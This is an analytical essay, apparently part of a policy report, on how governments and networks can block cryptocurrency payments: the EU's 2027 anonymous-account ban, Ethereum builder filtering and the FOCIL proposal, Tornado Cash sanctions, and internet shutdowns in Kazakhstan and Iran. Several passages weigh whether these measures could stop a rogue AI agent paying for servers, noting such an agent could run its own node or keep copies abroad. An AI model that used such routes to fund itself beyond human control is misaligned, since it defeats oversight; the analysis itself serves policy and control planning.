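Criminals still use privacy coins. At its peak in 2017, the darknet market AlphaBay accounted for an estimated 25% of daily Monero transactions. TRM Labs reports that 48% of the darknet markets that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero, a sharp increase on earlier years. That figure counts new markets rather than sales, and some of those markets may be very small. TRM Labs attributes the shift to better tracing of bitcoin and stablecoins, so more effective enforcement against traceable coins may have increased demand for Monero.

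### What the EU will ban in 2027

Article 79 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) bans anonymous accounts, whether for ordinary money or cryptocurrency, from 10 July 2027. The ban applies to banks, other financial institutions and crypto-asset service providers, which include exchanges and companies that store customers' coins. It also covers any account that lets customers hide their identity or make transactions harder to trace, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins".

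The article does not define an anonymous account, but it requires firms to check the owners of existing ones before anyone uses the accounts again. This suggests that an account is anonymous if the firm has not established who owns it. But an exchange that has checked a customer's passport would still break the rule by giving her an account from which she can send Monero.

The Regulation defines an anonymity-enhancing coin as one with built-in features designed to make transfer information anonymous, "either systematically or optionally". This definition covers Monero and, on a plain reading, Zcash. An exchange might argue that an account limited to transparent Zcash payments hides nothing and so falls outside Article 79. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether that argument works and whether viewing keys matter.

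Article 79 restricts what firms may offer. It places no duty on people who own the coins, miners who process payments, or friends who pay each other directly, so AMBCrypto was wrong to report that the law bans Monero and Zcash themselves. Recital 160, in the Regulation's explanatory introduction, exempts makers of hardware and software and providers of self-hosted wallets if they have no access to or control over the wallets.

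A woman in Paris will therefore still be able to keep Monero on her phone and send it to a friend, but she won't be able to buy it through an account at a licensed exchange in the EU. Anyone who sells Monero as a business would probably count as a service provider and have to follow the same rule.

### What the remaining routes cost

People who lose access to a large exchange can still use smaller offshore exchanges, swap services or peer-to-peer trading, but the price is less stable. Over 30 days, TRM Labs measured Monero's volatility at about two and a half times bitcoin's, and attributed this to a thinner and more fragmented market. At that ratio, if bitcoin typically moved by 2% in a day, Monero would move by 5%, so $200 held in Monero would typically gain or lose $10 in a day, compared with $4 in bitcoin.

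Thin trading also tends to widen the gap between buying and selling prices, as it may have done in India. Comparing Monero's gap before and after each delisting would be the most direct way to measure the cost to ordinary users.

Delistings also expose users to the risk that the other party in a trade fails to deliver. Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid (2025), in *Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges*, connect the popularity of exchanges without a central owner to the delistings. They also found a flaw in one such exchange, Haveno, that made some trades detectable and linked payments on Monero's blockchain to payments on Bitcoin's. Users who moved to Haveno for privacy could have lost some of it.

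Delisting can harm customers who did nothing wrong. KuCoin gave customers until 31 December to withdraw their Monero and warned that it might convert any left after that into stablecoins, but did not guarantee it would. Borrowers who had pledged Monero as collateral could lose it even if its price stayed the same, because KuCoin would stop counting it as collateral.

### Large sums and small ones

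Thin markets limit large payments much more than small ones. In spring 2025, a thief exchanged about $330 million in stolen bitcoin for Monero, and Monero's price briefly jumped by 50%, according to FXStreet's *Monero and Zcash hold steady despite EU's plan to ban privacy tokens*. As the price rose, the thief had to pay more for each coin, though other traders buying in response may have caused part of the jump.

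A common rule of thumb in finance is that a purchase moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. By that rule, if the thief caused the whole jump, a $10,000 purchase would have moved the price by only about 0.3%.

On 12 January 2026, people traded about $386 million of Monero, compared with $35.9 billion of bitcoin, according to Spirkovski's figures. Monero's price was unusually volatile that day, so its normal volume may be lower. After the Binance theft, nobody could freeze $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. Even at the 12 January volume, exchanging that amount for Monero would have required more than six days of all Monero trading.

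Ransom payments fit this pattern. TRM Labs reports that criminals often ask for Monero and sometimes offer a discount for it, but victims still pay the great majority of ransoms in bitcoin, which is easier to buy in large amounts. A thief could get around the market's limited size by making small trades over several months. The size of the market would hardly matter to a rogue AI agent with a server bill of a few hundred dollars a month, but the agent would still need a host that accepts Monero or someone willing to exchange it.

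### Privacy and traceability

Anyone who connects a person to an address on a public ledger can see that address's balance and history. Some protesters in Nigeria, for example, relied on cryptocurrency donations. If donors to a protest use a transparent coin, the police can list their addresses and ask exchanges for their names. A company that pays suppliers in such a coin may reveal its costs to competitors, and a person who pays a stranger may reveal enough savings to become a target for robbery.

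Supporters of traceability argue that financial firms can't spot linked payments or report suspicious ones if they can't see where the money came from. Transparency International U.S. (2026) argues that digital assets are now part of the infrastructure of financial crime. It cites TRM Labs' estimate of illicit flows in 2025 but treats such private estimates as "directional rather than definitive". TRM Labs also found that the illicit share of all cryptocurrency activity fell that year.

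Supporters of the EU's rule can reply to privacy advocates that it leaves self-hosted wallets alone and that people can still use cash, since the same Regulation lets businesses accept up to €10,000 of it. But nobody can send cash over the internet, and a dissident who receives Monero may need to exchange it for money to buy food. Privacy advocates can also point out that the Binance hackers moved money for weeks while investigators watched. Supporters can respond that tracing at least preserves a chance of seizing the money when the thief tries to spend it.

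Castro reports that Zach Pandl, Grayscale's head of research, defends viewing keys as a compromise that lets users decide who sees their payments. Grayscale profits from interest in Zcash. Viewing keys would work well for an honest company facing an audit. But a criminal could refuse to hand over the key or reveal only a wallet with no incriminating payments, and a repressive government could force a dissident to reveal everything.

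Limiting the size of withdrawals might protect more ordinary users than banning accounts. An exchange knows its customer's name and how much Monero it pays out, even if it can't see where the coins go next. It could allow small withdrawals and refuse large ones, much as the EU does with cash payments to businesses. Someone could still split a large sum among several exchanges, but each exchange would record their name and withdrawals.

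## Transaction filtering by Ethereum block builders

Anyone who assembles an Ethereum block can compare the addresses in waiting transactions with a sanctions list and leave out the transactions that match. Monero's miners can't do this because they can't see who is paying whom. Several companies started filtering transactions this way after August 2022, when the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts that nobody can switch off. The companies mainly wanted to protect themselves legally, but their filters also tested whether payments can be stopped inside the network, without the help of an exchange or a bank.

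### From the wallet to the block

Wallets normally send transactions to the public pool, but some send them privately to a block builder. Builders compete to put together the most profitable block. The order of transactions affects profit because someone who buys a token just before another person's large purchase can sell it at a higher price moments later. Traders call such profits MEV, short for maximal extractable value.

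Each builder sends a relay its block and a bid, which is the amount it will pay the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. The relay checks the block but shows the validator only the bid and a fingerprint of the contents. The validator signs the fingerprint that came with the highest bid, and the relay then publishes the whole block. This stops the validator from copying the builder's profitable trades, but it also means the validator can't tell whether the builder has left out any transactions.

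Validators collect these bids with a free program called MEV-Boost. More than 90% of them have adopted it, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), because they earn more with it than by building their own blocks.

Sanctions screening can happen at several points on this path. A builder can ignore transactions that involve a listed address, and a relay can refuse blocks that contain them. A validator can connect only to relays that promise to screen, or build its own blocks and apply its own filter. In 2022, most attention went to relays because there were only a few and they published their policies.

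### How many blocks came from screening relays

An early count, reported in The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*, found that only the relay owned by Flashbots, which developed MEV-Boost, was filtering transactions. Three others that claimed to comply, Blocknative, Eden Network and a bloXroute relay, were still passing on blocks with Tornado Cash transactions.

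The share of blocks from screening relays rose quickly. On 14 October 2022, it was above 51% for the preceding 24 hours, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*. It peaked at nearly 80% that November and had fallen to about 27% by May 2023. Since then, filtering has risen and fallen as a few large builders have changed their policies.

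Figures for peak filtering differ partly because some cover all blocks and others cover only blocks that validators got from builders. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) counts only builder-supplied blocks and finds that at first more than 80% of them came through relays that screened transactions.

Most blocks from a screening relay probably excluded nothing, because no sanctioned transaction was waiting at the time. These percentages are therefore probably higher than the share of blocks from which someone removed a payment, though the two are often confused. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found sanctioned transactions in 0.21% of blocks from the Flashbots relay and in over 14% of those from Manifold, which made no promise to screen. Even at Manifold, about six blocks in seven had none. Manifold's figure may be unusually high, because relays that didn't screen picked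 up transactions that others had refused.

The gap between the two relays shows that Flashbots' filter worked most of the time, but it worked less well when the list changed. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) found that none of the screening relays updated their filters promptly after the Treasury added new addresses on 8 November 2022. Nobody could remove the transactions that got through in the meantime.

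### How long a filtered payment waits

A payment that one builder leaves out stays in the pool, and the next builder can include it. If a share *c* of slots is filtered and each slot is independent of the last, the average wait is 1/(1 − *c*) slots, the same formula as on Bitcoin. With twelve-second slots, that is about 24 seconds when 51% of slots are filtered, 55 seconds at 78% and 20 minutes at 99%.

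Long waits are rare unless nearly everyone filters. If builders that filter produce a share *c* of blocks, the chance that a payment is still waiting after *k* slots is *c* to the power *k*. When that share is 78%, about one payment in 500 would still be waiting after five minutes.

Measured delays fit this formula well. After Ethereum switched from miners to validators, filtered transactions took 85% longer on average to enter a block. During the study period, 46% of blocks came from companies and validators that intended to comply with the sanctions, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85, also an 85% increase. The match is partly luck, since the share of filtered blocks changed from week to week and some filters let through transactions they were meant to block.

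A delay of seconds can still cost a trader money, because it gives others more time to see the pending trade and buy first. It makes little difference to someone who is sending savings or paying a bill. A rogue AI agent that rents a server by the month could easily wait 20 minutes. Like stablecoin freezes, the filters can't stop an agent whose address nobody has identified.

A government might try to solve the second problem by telling builders to refuse a whole class of payments, but builders would lose much more money by obeying than they did by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, which were few and so brought in little in fees. A builder that refused every stablecoin payment would lose much of its income and could no longer afford high bids. Validators usually take the highest bid, so a builder in another country would win most of the auctions.

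### Excluding a payment completely

As on Bitcoin, keeping a payment out permanently would require rejecting other people's blocks that contain it. A group of validators votes on each new block, and Ethereum's software builds on the branch of the chain with the most votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great explains that in 2022, validators that filtered their own blocks still voted for other people's blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. If validators with a majority of the deposited ether had stopped voting for those blocks, the blocks would have dropped out of the chain.

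The proposers of the rejected blocks would have lost their income, which would have pushed them to filter too, even if they opposed the sanctions. Users would have seen payments appear in a block and then disappear, including innocent payments that shared a block with a sanctioned one, although a later block could have included the innocent ones.

Ordinary software would keep following the majority's chain, because a block that omits transactions is still valid. But opponents could reject that chain and continue one of their own. Ethereum would then split into two networks with a shared transaction history, and everyone's coins would exist on both. Tether and Circle would have to decide which network's stablecoins to redeem for dollars.

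If 60% of the deposited ether backed one side and 40% the other, neither could finalise its blocks at first, because that requires votes from two thirds of the deposited ether. Finalised blocks are extremely expensive to reverse, and exchanges that wait for finality would have to delay their customers' deposits. On each side, the software would gradually shrink the deposits of validators who had left for the other side, until those who stayed held two thirds of the total.

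A government that ordered this would risk the payments of everyone on Ethereum to stop those of a few users. It would also need to control validators holding most of the deposited ether, many of them abroad.

### What happened to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash takes deposits in fixed sizes, such as 1 or 100 ether. The user later withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that she made one of the deposits without revealing which one. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the authorities say criminals have laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, much of it for North Korea's Lazarus Group.

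The sanctions reduced use of the mixer much more than the filters' short delays can explain. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, withdrawals, balances and new users on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Activity fell sharply after the listing, and the pools for the largest deposits emptied first. People with large sums had the most to lose if an exchange later refused coins from a sanctioned mixer. Falling cryptocurrency prices in 2022 probably account for some of the decline.

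Six users challenged the sanctions in court, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

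*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* found that use had not recovered by June 2025. The paper describes this as lasting damage, but its data end only three months after the delisting. A mixer also hides each user better when it has more users, so people had a reason to stay away until others came back.

The Treasury kept most of its power over cryptocurrency after the Fifth Circuit's decision. It can still sanction people and list their addresses, and the ruling did not cover contracts that developers can change. Builders therefore still have a list to screen against. Congress could also amend the law to cover contracts that nobody owns.

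The decision didn't end the criminal cases against Tornado Cash's developers either. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of laundering $2.2 billion in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

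Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, and she heard arguments in April 2026. His lawyer said knowing about misuse of software doesn't prove criminal intent. Prosecutors replied that Storm had maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing sanctioned hackers were using it. They also asked to retry him that October on the two undecided charges. Crypto Valley Journal points out that the retrial request conflicts with a Justice Department official's statement that the department would no longer authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised protocols.

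Prosecuting developers may discourage people from building new mixers, but it has no effect on existing contracts, which keep accepting deposits.

### A proposal to force payments into blocks

Ethereum's developers have designed a rule, called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), that would make filtering much harder. It would let a committee of 16 randomly chosen validators force transactions into each block. *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure second by second.

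In the first eight seconds of a slot, each committee member picks waiting transactions from the public pool and broadcasts them in a list of up to 8 KiB, enough for roughly 70 simple payments. At nine seconds, the other validators stop saving new lists. At eleven seconds, the builder of the next block adds to its block any missing transactions from the lists it has received. The proposer publishes the block at the start of the next slot.

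Four seconds later, the validators who vote on the block compare it with the lists they saved. They vote for it only if it contains every listed transaction, except those that don't fit or are invalid, for example because the sender no longer has enough money. A block that fails the test gets no votes and drops out of the chain. If a committee member sends out two different lists, the voters ignore both.

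A payment therefore needs only one committee member willing to list it. If 78% of validators would leave it off their lists, the chance that all 16 members do so is 0.78 to the power 16, or about 1.9%. The table compares average waits with and without FOCIL. The last two columns do not account for the builder's own choice.

| Share that filters | Average wait without FOCIL | Slots in which all 16 lists omit the payment | Average wait with FOCIL |
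|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 24 seconds | 0.002% | 12 seconds |
| 78% | 55 seconds | 1.9% | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 19% | 15 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 85% | 81 seconds |

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin counts 17 randomly selected participants who could get a payment included in each slot, according to MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Links FOCIL And EIP‑8141 As Core Pillars* (2026). The seventeenth is presumably the proposer, and counting it would lower the 1.9% to about 1.5%.

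These calculations assume that committee members decide independently. That assumption could fail even if nobody wanted to filter. Thiery and colleagues let each validator's software choose which transactions to list, and a commenter in the *EIP-7805* discussion warned that many programs might list those with the highest fees. All 16 members would then produce nearly the same 8 KiB list, although together they could list 128 KiB, and a low-fee payment could be left off every list.

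The 78% is also the share of blocks that came from screening relays, not the share of validators who would refuse to list a payment. A validator might use a screening relay only because it offers the highest bid. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. If their validators also listed such transactions, no more than 60% of validators would omit them, and all 16 members would omit them in only about 0.03% of slots.

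The same research found that individual proposers kept to the same policy over time, while builders changed theirs in response to legal events. This finding supports giving validators more say over what goes into a block. But the validators studied mostly accepted blocks made by others, and they might be more cautious if they had to write a sanctioned address on a list and sign it.

### Getting round the lists

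A builder could evade FOCIL by filling its block completely, because voters excuse a missing transaction if there was no room for it. This would soon become expensive, because Ethereum raises its minimum fee by up to 12.5% after each full block, and the builder would have to pay that fee on every transaction it used as filler. After ten minutes of full blocks, the fee would be about 360 times higher. However, the person whose payment was being blocked would face the same fee, as would everyone else on Ethereum.

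*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a stricter system called FairFIL, in which a builder that keeps excluding listed transactions loses the entire reward for its block. The paper calculates that this would make sustained filtering about ten times as expensive as under earlier designs. The calculation assumes that everyone involved acts to maximise profit, but a builder that fears prosecution might accept the loss or stop building blocks.

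FOCIL does not pay committee members. Thiery and colleagues argue that a payment system would add too much complexity, and that the design works as long as one member of each committee is honest. Relying on unpaid members seems reasonable for ordinary payments, but less so for sanctioned ones, because a member who included them would take a legal risk for no reward.

### The compliance objection

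Ameen Soleimani, founder of the service Privacy Pools, argued that FOCIL's benefits were overstated and that it would create legal risks for US validators, according to DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*.

A committee member could avoid part of that risk by leaving sanctioned transactions off its own list. Little would change for voters, who already accept other people's blocks that contain such transactions. Builders and proposers would have the most difficulty. Today an American builder can leave out a sanctioned payment and still sell its block. Under FOCIL, if any committee member listed the payment, the builder would have to include it or produce a block that nobody votes for.

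Supporters could answer that a rule binding everyone would protect builders, because no builder would choose to process the payment. A court might accept this, as it might for an internet provider that carries all traffic alike. But the builder would still have chosen to stay in the business. No court has ruled on the question. If American builders left, foreign ones would take over their blocks, and the US government would lose some of its influence over Ethereum.

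### Why FOCIL is on hold

Developers removed FOCIL from Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, to reduce the work involved, as the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) explains. They then made it one of the two main features of the following upgrade, Hegotá. In September 2026, the foundation still rated it "must-ship", according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026).

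Its own supporters withdrew it on 3 December 2026. Julian Ma, one of its designers, said they wanted to free developers to protect Ethereum against quantum computers and AI, The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reports. Quantum computers might one day work out private keys from public ones, and claims about AI's ability to find weaknesses in cryptography had alarmed the market that week.

Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which summarises a report by the outlet Unchained, says that all six teams developing Ethereum's transaction software supported removing FOCIL from the Hegotá upgrade. One developer called FOCIL too complex, and another said the design wasn't ready. Formal approval of the removal was due the following week. The removal applies only to Hegotá, so FOCIL could return in a later upgrade.

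For now, a few builders mostly control what enters a block. When FOCIL's supporters proposed it for an upgrade, two builders were producing more than 80% of Ethereum's blocks. If they produced exactly 80% and a government made both filter out a payment, the payment would wait five slots on average, or one minute. If they produced 95%, the average wait would be four minutes.

The Glamsterdam upgrade, tentatively planned for 26 January 2027, will move the auction between builders and validators into Ethereum's own software, so validators will be able to buy blocks without a relay. That should make screening by relays less important, but it won't stop builders from filtering.

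### Filters that block hacks

Some developers also want builders to leave out transactions that could harm smart contracts. Phylax, a security company, makes software that lets a contract's developers write rules about what must never happen to it, such as a lending market paying out more than it holds. A builder first runs each transaction on a copy of the ledger and drops any that would break a rule.

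This kind of filter doesn't need a list of addresses, so it can stop a thief nobody has identified. It also prevents the loss, whereas freezing stablecoins only limits the damage afterwards. Since the contract's developers choose the rules, the filter affects only people who use that contract. But a badly written rule could trap honest users' money, and developers could write one to exclude customers they don't like.

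The filter works only if every builder uses it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't. It is therefore better suited to networks built on top of Ethereum where a single company orders transactions. FOCIL would weaken the filter on Ethereum itself, because a committee member could list an attack from the public pool, perhaps unknowingly, and the builder would then have to include it.

These rules also don't stop ordinary payments. If a rogue AI agent sent USDT to a hosting company, the transaction wouldn't break any rule in either party's contracts. A filter could stop it only by checking for the agent's address, as the FBI asked node operators to do with the Binance hackers' addresses in October 2026.

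### Bitcoin's mining pools

On Bitcoin, mining pools usually choose the transactions, so a few companies could filter a large share of blocks, but they have rarely tried. In May 2021, the American company Marathon began mining blocks that left out transactions involving sanctioned addresses, but stopped within about a month after criticism from other Bitcoin users. In 2023, the developer known as 0xB10C noticed that a handful of transactions from sanctioned addresses were missing from blocks mined by F2Pool, one of the largest pools. F2Pool's co-founder said he would switch the filter off until the community reached wider agreement.

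Marathon had only a small share of the hash rate, so its filter barely delayed anyone. Pools also have less control over their miners than their size suggests, because a miner who dislikes a pool's policy can switch to another within minutes. A government could order the large pools on its territory to filter, but miners who wanted the fees from the excluded transactions would have a reason to move to a pool abroad.

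## Blocking cryptocurrency traffic on the internet

A government that can't make miners or validators refuse a payment can try to keep the payment from reaching them. It can block an exchange's website, block the gateways that wallets use, drop the traffic between nodes, or shut down the internet altogether.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What still works | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
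| Blocking exchange websites and apps | Internet providers and app stores | Self-hosted wallets, private trades, and the exchange itself through a VPN | Customers with money on the exchange, and any site that shares its internet address |
| Blocking public gateways to a blockchain | Gateway companies or internet providers | Other gateways, or a node of one's own | Users of games, lending services and other apps that rely on the same gateways |
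| Dropping traffic between nodes | Internet providers with filtering equipment | Wallets that reach a gateway over an ordinary web connection | Users of VPNs and other services that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Shutting down the internet | Telecom companies or a state gateway | Satellite links, exempted users and perhaps a domestic network | Nearly everyone in the country |

### Websites, gateways and node traffic

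Website blocks are the cheapest of these measures because many internet providers already block sites for other reasons. India and Nigeria used them against Binance. They work less well where people are used to getting around them. In Iran, 49 of the world's 100 most popular websites are inaccessible, and more than 80% of people use VPNs to reach blocked sites and services, according to *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of unofficial iPhone app stores there.

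Blocking gateways also affects people who hold their own keys. A node has to download and check the whole ledger, so most wallets rely on a company's node, the gateway, to look up balances and pass on payments. The FBI has asked gateway operators to block addresses used by hackers, and a state could order them to block all its residents. People who run their own node don't need a gateway. Running a node is too much trouble for most people, but probably not for an AI agent that already rents a server.

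Internet providers have to recognise the traffic between nodes to block it. Bitcoin's standard software now encrypts this traffic by default, which makes it harder to identify. A government can avoid this problem by allowing only a few kinds of traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports that Iran's network forwarded only DNS, which looks up website addresses, and the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS.

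A filter like this would block ordinary node traffic, along with many VPNs and the tools engineers use to manage remote servers. But wallets usually contact gateways over HTTPS, so their requests would get through with other web traffic unless the government also blocked the gateways. In June 2025, Iran both filtered traffic by protocol and severely slowed connections. International traffic fell by about 90%, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), and searches related to VPNs rose by about 707%.

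### Why one open path is enough

A simple bitcoin payment takes up about 250 bytes, the length of two or three sentences. To follow the ledger, a basic wallet needs an 80-byte summary of each block, or about 12 kilobytes a day, plus a short proof for each payment it receives. The wallet can sign a payment offline, so the sender only has to get the signed message to one node abroad.

A block therefore has to close every path. Suppose a country has 20 separate links to the outside, and its filter has a 90% chance of stopping a payment on each. The chance of stopping it on all 20 is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. A country can do much better if its links share gateways. Iran, for example, sends nearly all its international traffic through two state-controlled gateways.

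A node cut off from the outside can still check signatures and exchange messages with nearby nodes, but it can't receive new blocks from abroad. If nobody in the cut-off area is mining, its copy of the ledger stops growing and new payments stay unconfirmed. If miners there have a share *s* of the hash rate and can still reach each other, they find a block every 10/*s* minutes on average and build a separate ledger.

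That ledger would be almost unusable in most countries. CoinShares' *Bitcoin is predictably popular in crisis-ridden Iran* estimates that Iran's miners contribute roughly 9 of the network's approximately 1,000 exahashes per second. On their own, these miners would find a block about every 18 and a half hours and would need more than four years to find the 2,016 blocks in a full difficulty period.

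When the connection returns, nodes adopt the ledger with the most computing work behind it, which would almost certainly be the one kept outside the country. Payments on the discarded ledger go back to waiting for confirmation. They fail if the sender has spent the same coins on the outside ledger, so a shopkeeper in the cut-off country could hand over goods and later lose the payment.

### Where the nodes are

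Damaging the whole network requires cutting off many nodes or miners at once, and early research suggested this might be easy. In *Hijacking Bitcoin*, Apostolaki, Zohar and Vanbever (2016) found that 63 ranges of internet addresses, or 0.012% of all such ranges, contained 20% of Bitcoin's nodes. According to a summary in *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019), they also found that three internet providers carried 60% of Bitcoin traffic, and that someone who diverted traffic on a large scale could have isolated up to half the hash rate or delayed blocks by up to 20 minutes. Large mining pools could reduce this danger by connecting through several providers.

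Many nodes have since moved to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several relays. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026) reports that Tor nodes grew from 216 of 10,323 reachable Bitcoin nodes in 2019 to 13,254 of 20,766, or 64%, in 2025. Reachable nodes accept connections from strangers and make up about 40% of the full network.

Wu and Neumueller also matched 68 undersea cable faults with Bitcoin node counts, and found that 87% of the faults changed the number of nodes by less than 5%. The largest fault, off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, damaged seven or eight cables and affected 13 African countries, but the affected region had only five to seven nodes. Accidents in places with so few nodes are weak evidence of how a deliberate block would affect the network if it were imposed where most nodes are.

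The model treats the network as seriously disrupted when more than 10% of the nodes outside Tor lose their connection. If undersea cables fail at random, 72% to 92% of them must fail before that happens. Losing 5% of routing capacity is enough if the networks with the most nodes are disconnected first. The five largest hosts are Hetzner, OVH, Comcast, Amazon and Google Cloud, so a few governments could apply this pressure through company law without cutting cables.

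Wu and Neumueller reply that Tor nodes would keep running even if every other node disappeared. That is too optimistic for a legal ban, because a Tor node also runs on somebody's machine, which may belong to one of the same five companies. Germany, France and the Netherlands together host most of Tor's relay capacity. Their many connections protect Tor against cable faults, but the concentration would make Tor easier to restrict if the three governments acted together. Such restrictions would also cut off dissidents and journalists who use Tor for other reasons.

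Even a large loss of nodes wouldn't necessarily stop payments. The remaining nodes could still pass messages to miners.

### Kazakhstan, January 2022

Kazakhstan provides the best test of how an internet shutdown affects hash rate, because many miners had moved there after China's ban. It had about 18% of the world's hash rate in August 2021, according to Cambridge research cited in TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet*. Cloudflare (2022) recorded that mobile traffic began to fall on 4 January 2022, during protests over fuel prices, and that the government then cut almost all connections. Miners' machines may still have had power, but without the internet they couldn't receive new blocks or send out their own.

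During Kazakhstan's internet shutdown, about 12% of Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate disappeared within hours, according to data cited by Fortune (2022). An estimate over so short a period could fall that much by chance, but this is less likely because several pools declined together. The Block's *Bitcoin mining pool hashrates fall amid Kazakhstan internet shutdown* (2022) reported falls of 11.6% at AntPool, 12.8% at F2Pool and 19.2% at ViaBTC. By 6 January, the hash rate of major pools was about 14% lower than two days earlier, according to Reuters reporting in Inquirer's *Bitcoin network power drops as Kazakhstan shutdown hits crypto miners*.

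With 14% of the hash rate gone, a block takes 11.6 minutes on average instead of ten, a delay that a person sending bitcoin from Germany that week would hardly have noticed. Most people in Kazakhstan couldn't send any bitcoin for hours at a time, although ForkLog (2022) reported that some providers stayed online.

Headlines have overstated the role of shutdowns in other falls in hash rate. Hash rate dropped in June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, but the investment firm NYDIG attributed the drop to American miners switching off during a heatwave. NYDIG found no evidence that the conflict was responsible, CoinShares reports.

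### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's internet shutdowns disrupted residents' access far more than the Bitcoin network. Iran cut off most international traffic twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted about two and a half weeks. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until 26 May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains that a state company discarded traffic at the country's international gateway. The number of Iranian devices visible from outside fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000. A separate domestic network was designed to keep government and other critical services running.

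Cryptocurrency transaction volume also fell by about 80% between 27 February and 1 March, according to TRM Labs' *How Iran’s Crypto Market is Reacting to Conflict*, which attributes the fall largely to the shutdown. But other restrictions were in place at the same time. The exchanges Wallex and Ramzinex suspended cryptocurrency withdrawals, and Tabdeal processed them only twice a day. The central bank also ordered exchanges to halt trading between USDT and the toman, Iran's everyday currency unit. The shutdown probably caused some of the suspensions, but the central bank could have ordered its halt without the shutdown.

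Analysts disagreed about whether money was leaving Iran. According to Protos' *Nobitex users rush for exit after Tehran airstrikes crash Iranian currency*, Elliptic reported that withdrawals from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, rose 700% minutes after the first airstrikes and peaked at almost $3 million an hour. TRM Labs attributed a similar increase, of nearly $3 million over the day, to Nobitex moving its own funds between wallets, and warned against treating the flows as capital flight. Protos also reported that some exchanges' websites were offline, while TRM Labs described the exchanges as operating. Both may be right, because a site can be unreachable from abroad and still work on Iran's domestic network.

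The figures for June 2025 are even harder to interpret. Cryptocurrency flows into Iran fell by more than 50% from a year earlier, according to TRM Labs' *Iran's Crypto Economy in 2025* (2025), but a war, an internet shutdown and a $90 million hack of Nobitex all happened that month.

Bitcoin activity in Iran recovered during the long internet shutdown of 2026, even though most people remained offline. It rose from roughly 20% of its earlier level at the start to more than 75% by the end, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The article doesn't name its data source and warns that transactions can't show whether households could reach their wallets. Connectivity stayed at 1% to 2% of capacity for weeks, according to NetBlocks data in Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026).

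Unequal access is one possible explanation for the recovery. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes a tiered system in which some users kept or bought connections while most had none. Organisations close to the state were well placed to stay online, and they handle a large part of Iran's cryptocurrency. Wallets linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, received more than $3 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by DL News. OODA Loop gives Chainalysis's total for Iran that year as more than $7.78 billion. If these organisations stayed online, the shutdown may have blocked ordinary savers more effectively than the targets of sanctions.

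Chainalysis found that bitcoin withdrawals from Iranian exchanges to personal wallets rose sharply in the days before the January shutdown. Moving coins to a personal wallet protected them from an exchange failure or freeze, but their owners still needed an internet connection to spend them.

The shutdown also harmed many people who had never used cryptocurrency. Businesses lost contact with foreign customers, and patients couldn't get their medical records. Mint reports that more than a million people were out of work, though the war caused some of the job losses. The economist Mohammad Reza Farzanegan estimated that about 10 million jobs depended directly or indirectly on Iran's digital economy.

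Satellite internet could make future shutdowns harsher. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if Starlink terminals became widespread, the state would have to cut off electricity to stop internet access in a crisis (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

### What an international block would require

A national block cuts off people in the country that imposes it. An AI agent on a server abroad can keep paying its host, because neither its payments nor the miners' blocks need to pass through that country. It would lose contact only with customers or helpers there. An agent hosted inside the country could lose its connection, but any copy of it elsewhere could keep operating with the same private key.

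Governments in nearly every country where an agent could rent a server would therefore have to act together. Internet providers would have to drop node traffic and block Tor, and hosting companies would have to find and remove nodes on their machines. Gateway companies would have to refuse customers, and satellite operators would have to cooperate. Governments would also have to keep looking for new gateways and nodes for as long as the block lasted.

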